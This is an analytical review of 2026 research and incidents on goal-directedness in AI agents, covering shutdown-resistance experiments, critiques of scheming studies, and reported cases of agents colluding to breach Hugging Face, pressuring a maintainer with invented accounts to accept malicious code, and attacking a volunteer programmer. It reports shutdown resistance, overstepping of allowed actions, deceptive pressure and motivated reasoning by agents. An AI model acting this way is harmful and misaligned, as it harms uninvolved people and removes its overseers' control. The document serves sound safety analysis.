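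The results suggest that effort is something more than ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Long conversations don't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

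However, the score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing brevity very effectively. A model with a low score may therefore still have goals, and even a high score doesn't show that the goal is the model's own.

### Looking for a goal inside the model

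Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in simulated grids where it had to reach a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it had not just learned to handle certain layouts. Swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference either. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run.

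A goal explains these results well, but not what happened when the researchers removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. This could be a habit or a second goal. Researchers could distinguish the two with a version of the lever test for rats, by telling the model that it will lose points for collecting keys and seeing whether it still collects them.

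The researchers also trained a small program, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one, so the model may have made many of its mistakes while still trying to reach the goal, but with an inaccurate map.

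This evidence is incomplete. Over all moves, the real grid fitted the model's choices slightly better than the reconstructed map did, with about 87% of moves correct on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. On List's account, a belief must also affect what the system does. When the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal was somewhere else, its choices changed only if they did this in every layer at once. They consider a causal link between the map and the moves unproven.

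### Consistent mistakes and random ones

A model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a model with no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same tasks many times and split each model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

They call the random share, variance divided by total error, the model's incoherence. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10:

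| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 and 16 equally often | 16 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 6 and 14 equally often | 0 | 16 | 1 |

The real tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error was random. This might have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate, but more of their error was still random.

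Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent, and sometimes less, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their systematic error shrank faster than their random error, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

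Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, the argument from instrumental convergence is less worrying, because an agent has to stick to a long plan to take power from people.

But incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random. If the total error falls from 100 to 10 while incoherence rises from 40% to 80%, the random error falls from 40 to 8, so the model has become less erratic even though it is more "incoherent". Random mistakes also don't show that a model lacks a goal. A student who guesses on a hard exam might give different answers if she took it again, but she would want to pass both times.

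The choice of tasks also matters. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve. For example, a model rewarded for customer satisfaction might learn to flatter customers consistently.

Averaging E attempts reduces the variance from random error to about 1/E of its original value. This works for exam questions, but a coding agent can't average over irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

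### What longer tasks show

Random errors haven't stopped models from completing longer and longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the longest its present tasks can reliably measure.

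These results are good evidence that models can keep pursuing a task. If one mistake ruins a 500-step task, a model has to get each step right 99.86% of the time to succeed in half its runs. A less accurate model can succeed that often only if it detects and corrects its mistakes, as we'd expect of a system that keeps track of its goal.

METR's time horizons don't show whose goal a model is pursuing, because METR sets the tasks and decides what counts as success. A model that valued the result, one that only followed instructions, and one that cooperated for now because it wanted something else could all have the same time horizon. The figures also don't separate failures caused by lack of skill from those caused by "goal drift", the term Arike, Donoway and colleagues use in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* for an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over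 time.

METR's time horizon measures whether a model can carry out a long task, not whether it cares about distant results, and the argument that seeking power is worthwhile for an agent depends on both. An accountant can work on a tax return for weeks without caring what happens to the client next year.

### Whether a model's preferences are stable

One way to look for a model's own goals is to give it many choices and check whether its answers are consistent. In economics, consistent choices fit a single utility function, a set of numbers that describes how much each option is valued. For example, someone who values an apple at two pears and a pear at three plums should value an apple at six plums. If they value it at four plums, no single set of numbers describes their preferences.

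Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models have stable values of this kind, and that these emerge as models get larger. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim by systematically varying the choices. They found significant incoherence in even the most capable models, and no sign that greater capability eliminates it. Models did become more coherent when they had time to reason. *The Hot Mess of AI* also found that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in most models, although runs that happened to go on longer than usual for a given question were more erratic.

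Some of a language model's preferences are more stable across contexts than others. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports over 1.2 million choices by five models in five deployment contexts. The models' overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by large factors. For example, a model might always prefer finishing a job to saving money, but be willing to spend ten pounds on it in one context and a hundred in another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how often 30 models favoured the long term under eight descriptions of the situation. The figure moved by more than 20 percentage points for some models and barely moved for others.

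Asking models what they value is not a reliable way to learn their preferences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from the ones their choices revealed.

People's choices also depend on how you word a question, so instability doesn't show that models have no preferences, but it does make their behaviour hard to predict. We might learn from a stable ranking that a model would rather finish its task than stop. Whether it would break a rule to finish depends on how much it is willing to give up, and the evidence suggests that this is what varies. Good or bad behaviour in one context is therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour in another.

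The instability extends to judgements about other people's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge what a user would want from flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Although this isn't evidence about what the models themselves want, it is a problem for any machine that, like the robot in the off-switch game, is supposed to work out what its owner wants and act on it.

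### Two explanations of a shutdown result

In an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, some models did not follow an instruction to shut down when doing so would have left a task unfinished. One explanation is that they were trying to preserve themselves. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed a simpler explanation, that the models had been given incompatible instructions without being told clearly which mattered more.

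The two explanations make different predictions about what should happen when the instructions change. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Change | If the model wants to survive | If the instructions were unclear | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Resistance | Resistance | 7% |
| Tell it in advance that it must comply | Little change | More compliance | 84% |
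| Say that shutting down takes priority over everything else | Little change | Nearly full compliance | 100% |
| Add that it will be wiped and replaced | Less compliance | No change | 100% |
| Ask it to shut down only after the task is finished | Resistance | Full compliance | 100% |

The second explanation fits the results much better. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. The 7% figure makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because the researchers counted even slightly delayed compliance as a failure.

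The result doesn't rule out resistance, because a model that complies in all 1,000 of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The exact wording of the instructions also matters. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Google DeepMind got a similar result with Palisade's wording.

The second version is also ambiguous at best. In it, 16% of runs failed even though the prompt had told the model to comply, but in 89% of those failures the model's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model's behaviour in what looks like a puzzle may not reliably predict its behaviour at work.

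A commenter on the post objected that the case for instrumental convergence never relied on a survival instinct. The commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown because it would be unable to finish its task is already following the logic that worries people, and that clear instructions only outweigh that logic for now. One of the researchers replied that avoiding an interruption to one assigned task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment is not evidence of that tendency.

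The researcher is right about what the experiment shows, since models that had finished the task let themselves be shut down. But this is less reassuring for an agent that runs continuously, because it may always have unfinished work. The post describes the behaviour as an accident risk, not as evidence that the model has an agenda of its own.

### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming" too often fails to rule out simpler explanations. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

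A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She may have been coining a phrase, or signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded all the exchanges between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

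Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** In a famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and deceived him by pretending to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** In one study, models underperformed on a test after the researchers had told them to. This may show only that models follow instructions.
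- **Unclear theory.** If a prompt asks a model both to finish a task and to shut down, its wavering sounds sinister. A model might waver in the same way if the prompt told it to recommend one dessert and also said that another was better.
- **Mental vocabulary.** One paper concluded that models often "know" when researchers are testing them, because they can tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations. But a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

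A model's written reasoning also shouldn't be taken at face value. In one study, researchers gave models hints that often changed their answers, but the models mentioned the hints only 20–30% of the time. So the changes in Gemini's compliance are better evidence about its behaviour than the reasons it wrote down.

The dessert comparison would be a useful experiment, but it wouldn't make the original behaviour harmless, because a system that wavers over an order to stop could do damage, unlike one that wavers over a dessert. The same applies to the comparison of a model to an actor. We can infer little about an actor's own desires from a villainous role, but a coding agent playing a reckless engineer can delete real files, whereas the actor only has a prop gun.

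Summerfield and colleagues answer several objections in advance. They accept the objection that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly, so waiting for every control condition could delay a useful warning. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts much of the critique, including the point that experiments may show what models can do rather than what they tend to do. It still finds the behaviours concerning enough to justify looking for them in ordinary use.

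Another objection is that when a catastrophe is possible, we should accept weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes shouldn't affect our judgement of whether something is true. This is right, but the stakes can still affect what we do. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when

p · L > C.

If scheming would do 1,000 times as much harm as the precautions against it, a probability of scheming above 0.1% is enough to justify them. Someone can therefore support strict precautions and still think that present models probably don't scheme.

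The argument for playing down the danger of a model that could scheme but has no tendency to is less convincing. The reason given is that people can tell a fully compliant model what to do, but a criminal could do that too. The shutdown results also show that it can take several attempts to tell a model clearly what you want.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used a more realistic test to look directly for a tendency to sabotage safety research. They gave four frontier models work as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do some of the work. Refusing openly is not scheming, because the people in charge can see it and respond.

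## Incidents with AI agents in 2026 and how they are explained

In July 2026, AI agents in two cybersecurity tests acted against people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. In a third case that year, outside any test, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and most of them joined the attack on 11 July. Two of the investigators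 work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the break-in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters turned off for the test.

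Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but few refrained from taking part. One called the attack malicious and did not join. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but dropped the idea when a different agent objected. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in late July. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

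| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed.

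In August, AISI couldn't say whether the agent thought its targets were real people. The answer affects how we should judge the agent's behaviour, because someone who insults what she thinks is a chatbot hasn't set out to hurt anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation to investigate this (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

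The researchers also edited the model's summary of its work so far to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model also never made the opposite mistake of giving bad reasons for thinking a target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, which seems apt because a model that was merely confused should make mistakes in both directions and respond to evidence.

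The people in these reruns really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was true even though its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems right, because a model that concludes people are simulated regardless of the evidence would conclude the same about real people.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

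Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts. He rejected a contribution from an agent that someone had set up with OpenClaw, a platform for building digital assistants. The agent then researched him and published a post on its blog presenting a routine review as prejudice, according to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. The agent's owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.

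This is the only one of the three incidents that happened in ordinary use, and it has the weakest evidence. Outsiders can't easily check what the owner told the agent to do, and an owner who had ordered the post would have had good reason to deny it.

### What is missing from the record

There are other cases. The Indian Express mentions disclosures by Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. But people hear about such incidents because they are alarming, and few people would publish a report about an agent that failed a test and stopped.

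It is hard to say how common the behaviour is. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part, but if OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents in all, the 700 attackers would be only 3.5% of them. The investigators' transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so we can't tell from them what the others would have done if they had found the board.

In the AISI case, Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the original run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This is good evidence that the model matters as well as the situation, but it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would reach that point by itself. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious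 Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed that they were being tested.

Most of the evidence also comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, agreed the scope with the company and let it remove confidential information. They say they note any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

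Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. That makes a publicity stunt unlikely in this case, although some commentators suspected one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Four explanations of the Hugging Face attack

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test | They continue after finding the answer, and lose interest in places that reveal nothing about scoring | Teach agents to accept failure | Doesn't settle this |
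| Training and a faulty test produced the behaviour | It appears earlier, in training, and mostly on tasks that agents can't solve | Reward agents for stopping, and repair the tests | The developers who trained and tested the model |
| People did it through a tool | Different human decisions would have prevented it | Better monitoring, clear rules for stopping a test, legal liability | The company and its staff |
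| The agents recombined language without intending anything | Similar episodes recur wherever language models have open-ended tasks and tools | Rules that keep adapting | Harder to place, since nobody fully controls language |

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. This explains some of what happened, but the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes within hours of setting up the message board, and they could have stopped there if they had only wanted the answers.

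The agents continued for days because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found each code. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their results. Their behaviour is hard to explain without attributing a goal and a false belief to them, which makes it one of the better cases for taking the intentional stance towards a language model.

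The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 in shared access or credentials. An agent could have several motives, but understanding the scorer seemed to be the main one for about 60.

These figures are less reliable than they look. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The model had also taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The researchers who drew lessons from ape language also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives it. The agents' actions are better evidence. For example, one leading coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after finding no connection to its own test.

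The agents also behaved partly as instrumental convergence predicts, since agents with different tasks sought the same access and credentials. But some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances of a good score by seeing the code too early. An agent that wants a good score has little reason to keep running once it can't get one, so a desire to score well explains their choices better than a desire to survive. That desire is also a problem for the argument from borrowed goals, because deceiving the scorer served no human aim.

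### Where the motive came from

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to training as well as the test. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this. Unauthorised communication also increased, and OpenAI thinks it spread from exercises in which agents were supposed to work together.

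The test made things worse. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times.

Frustration may be only part of the reason, since an agent stuck on a hard task also runs longer and has more time to find the board. AISI's experience suggests that the behaviour can occur without an impossible task. Still, OpenAI's plan to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping is sensible whichever of these explanations is right.

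OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is encouraging, but it may not be enough when many agents are running. If 2,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction leaves 20, and a single agent started the message board.

The METR and Redwood inquiry didn't cover OpenAI's account of training, so it provides no outside confirmation of that account. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. OpenAI's explanation doesn't flatter the company, but it makes the problem sound like one that OpenAI knows how to fix.

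### Human decisions

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents' instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness. The claim that people attacked Hugging Face through a tool is therefore false if taken literally.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by agents brought down an internal system. Security staff repaired it, and testing resumed before the people leading the response understood what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

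So different decisions would probably have prevented the attack. This is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't show that the agents were just tools. A tiger that escapes through an open gate is still an agent, even if the zookeeper who left the gate open is to blame.

### Recombining language

The essayist Warwick Powell attributes the incidents to how language works, rather than to a simple failure by laboratories to control their agents or to intentions in the agents. He argues that language has no fixed link to the world or to what a speaker means. People constantly make new meanings by recombining old ones, and language models do the same without the body, history and culture that restrain people. Models given open-ended tasks and tools will therefore produce strategies that nobody planned. Powell concludes that better training alone won't prevent this, so governance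 has to be open-ended too.

His account fits some of the evidence. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO". Changing the model's instructions also changed its behaviour greatly, as we'd expect if it was continuing a text. Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to those for Mythos 5 in models from other companies.

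But Powell's account doesn't explain why the trouble was concentrated on tasks the agents couldn't solve. Nor does it explain why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than other models in the same position, since all of them recombine language. He also grants that the agents' strategies were competent means to an end. Dennett holds that if we can reliably predict what a system does from its ends, there is nothing more to its having intentions. Powell can insist that real intentions require more, but then he needs to say what we would expect to see if the agents had them.

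His view is a useful warning against expecting one fix to solve the problem. It also makes a laboratory harder to blame for failing to control every word its agents produce, though the laboratory still decides whether those words can operate a computer.

### Legal agents without moral agency

The incidents have encouraged some people to ask whether the law should recognise AI agents. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) begins with the AISI case and argues that a system can matter to the law without being a moral agent. For him, moral agency depends on inner motives and intentions, while legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby has legal rights but can't sign a contract, so having legal rights isn't the same as being a legal agent.

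Fourie combines this distinction with two others, between individuals and groups and between humans and non-humans. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of agency:

| | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral | An adult (conventional) | An AI system with moral duties (controversial) |
| Individual, legal | An adult who signs a contract (conventional) | An AI system that is itself liable (controversial) |
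| Collective, moral | A nation answerable for an atrocity (contested) | A company with moral duties (contested) |
| Collective, legal | A people that owes reparations (contested) | A company that can sue (conventional) |

He suggests considering legal agency for individual AI systems when nobody can adequately trace their actions to a human decision. It would add to the responsibility of developers and owners rather than replace it.

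The distinction is useful, and courts already rely on it when they fine companies. But the July incidents are weak examples of the gap Fourie wants to fill. We know who ran both tests, and both organisations have admitted making decisions that contributed to the incidents.

It is also unclear which agent the law would recognise at Hugging Face. Fourie cites the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued that a random collection of people can't be morally responsible but a group with a procedure for making decisions can. The 700 agents fall in between. They divided up work and let one another veto plans, but they also ignored requests and interfered with one another. Most of them stopped running on 12 July, so a court could not have fined them after that.

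### A new species?

Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, predicts in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that many agents will operate with no one controlling them or answering for them. He finds it helpful to see such agents as "something like a new species" and compares living with them to domesticating animals.

Joseph himself points out two limits of the comparison. We may not want to extend our moral feelings about animals to software. We also usually picture an animal doing harm in a single violent act, whereas a swarm of agents might cause harm gradually, with no single agent posing much risk.

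He says that shutting down a rogue agent requires tracing the harm to it, finding its hardware and whoever is responsible, and having a way to force a shutdown. The Hugging Face case supports his first point. OpenAI owned the agents and the computers, yet it took until 20 July to connect them to an attack that had begun in earnest on 11 July. An agent on rented servers in another country could be much harder to trace.

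The comparison to a new species fits the ownerless agents that Joseph expects better than the agents in the July incidents. Unlike a wild population, the July agents depended on computers that OpenAI and AISI could switch off. "New species" also suggests something that arrived by itself, but companies choose to build these systems and decide what they can access.

Like Sekatskaya, Joseph would consider offering agents rights in exchange for obligations, though he treats legal personhood as an administrative convenience. His proposal assumes that an agent would value the rights enough to meet the obligations. The agents that gave up their own runs make this assumption doubtful.

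### "It wasn't me"

A bioethicist argues in Truthdig that granting AI agents personhood would be a mistake because it invites "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the machine for what they set it up to do. An agent can produce an apology, but it can't bear a penalty or repair the damage as a person can. Shambaugh's case shows how tempting it is to blame the machine. The owner said the agent acted on its own, which may be true, but a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite even when the dog acted on its own.

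The danger is in treating "the agent did it" as a complete explanation. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack involved actions "that no human directed" and listed its own failures in the same report, and both statements can be true. Someone who avoids the word "agent" can shift blame just as easily by calling the event a glitch.

Truthdig's essay keeps the word "agency" and proposes "authorized agency" as an alternative to personhood. Every agent would have written limits on what it may do and to whom, and a publicly named person would be responsible for its actions, even those that exceeded the limits. That person could always switch the agent off, and others could trace its actions back to whoever authorized them.

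Such rules would have helped Shambaugh, who received an anonymous message, by giving him a named owner to complain to. They would have changed less at OpenAI, where ownership was clear and the agents already had limits. Someone there also needed to notice that the agents were ignoring those limits.

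## Experiments and surveys on people's reactions to machine agency

Calling a machine an agent can affect people even if it tells them nothing new about the machine. A common worry is that people who hear the word will imagine something with a will of its own, conclude that nobody will be able to stop it, and become more afraid of losing control. Psychologists have tested parts of this explanation, usually by giving two groups different descriptions of a machine and comparing their reactions.

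The word "agent" can't be the only source of people's fear of AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that the first recorded use of "robot" was in a play about robots that rebel against humanity. They also cite a 2023 survey, conducted when few people had used a coding agent, in which 48% of American adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction.

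### Robots that can disobey

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed American participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some people as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. People who saw the "autonomous" robots considered robots in general a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They also had a more negative attitude towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

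The description combined autonomy with the ability to ignore commands, so the fear may not come from autonomy alone. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts itself every morning is autonomous in the weak sense, yet it stops when you press the button. Telling people that a robot can ignore commands tells them they may be unable to control it, so it's hardly surprising that they feel threatened. To know how much autonomy contributes by itself, we would need another group who saw robots that were autonomous but always obeyed.

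Stein, Liebold and Ohler (2019) looked at where such feelings come from. In their laboratory, 125 people met a virtual reality character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Concern about control over the situation and beliefs about human uniqueness both predicted how threatened people felt, and people who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. This suggests that some of the discomfort is about human status rather than safety. But everyone met the same supposedly autonomous system, so the study can't show that autonomy caused the discomfort.

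### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues separated autonomy from disobedience, using an invented assistant called Corion. In their first experiment, 254 American adults read about Corion, which does calculations and searches for information. One group read that Corion acts independently and can turn itself on at any time. In an example, a breeze cools the room and Corion drops its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other group read that Corion can never turn itself on.

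The researchers then asked how far people agreed with statements such as that robots and AIs may harm future generations. People who had read about the autonomous Corion agreed more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Psychologists often divide such a difference by the typical spread of the answers, here about 1.7 points:

d = (M₁ − M₀) / SD ≈ 0.48 / 1.7 ≈ 0.28.

The effect is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would be more worried roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference.

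A second experiment, with 256 other people, varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning it could sense and feel. The table gives d for each description.

| What people rated | Autonomous or not | Sentient or not |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a mind Corion has | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| How sentient Corion is | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| How autonomous Corion is | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Whether AI deserves respectful treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
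| Whether fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Whether AI is harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Whether to ban some advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

Autonomy affected people's impressions of Corion much more than their views of how harmful AI is. It also made them somewhat more willing to treat AI well. So attributing agency to a machine can make people more considerate as well as more worried.

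Across their four experiments, with 2,702 participants, Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy increased perceived threat but had no effect on support for bans. Złotowski and colleagues had earlier found that autonomy increased opposition to robotics research. One possible reason for the difference is that Corion never disobeys anyone. Another is that the later experiments asked different questions, including one about a ban on AI-enhanced humans, which someone could oppose while wanting strict limits on autonomous assistants.

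We also can't learn much from these results about "agents" as companies now use the word, because a coding agent falls somewhere between the two Corions. The autonomous Corion replaces its assigned task with a goal of its own, which is autonomy in the strong sense, and the other takes almost no initiative.

### Thinking machines and feeling machines

Psychologists in this research divide "mind" into at least two capacities: "agency", the capacity to plan and act, and "experience", the capacity to sense and feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes the survey that popularized this distinction, in which people judged 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. They rated the robot higher in agency than a young chimpanzee but lower than a five-year-old child, and about equal to a dead person in experience.

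In 2012, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner applied the distinction to people's discomfort with machines. *Mind reading machines* summarizes their work and later studies as showing that machines with experience are harder for people to accept than machines with agency, and often seem eerier. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) compared reactions to a robot described as just a tool, as able to plan and control itself, or as able to feel. The planning robot seemed eerier than the tool, and the feeling robot eerier still.

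Eeriness is different from a fear of losing control, though. People can find a waxwork very eerie without fearing that they will lose control of it. The Corion experiments suggest that the two reactions have different causes, since autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did overall, and the effect of sentience was inconsistent.

People find it hard to separate agency from experience. The description of the autonomous Corion was about independence and goals, but it made readers much more likely to think that Corion could feel. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against this inference, because a system can be competent, or an agent in a functional sense, without having any experience. A company that calls its product an agent may therefore lead people to believe that the product can feel, even if the company hasn't claimed that.

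*I, Robot*, a paper on how a robot's appearance affects its perceived danger, found that people who attributed more agency or experience to robots also expected more damage to humans and their identity. The causation could run in either direction, since people who already find a robot threatening may be quicker to attribute agency to it.

### Handing over control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) measured people's sense of losing control, which general ratings of threat don't isolate. It compared reactions to a purely human administration with reactions to one that uses AI for routine tasks, and described the AI as bringing clear benefits. The AI version increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.48), although they also saw advantages in it.

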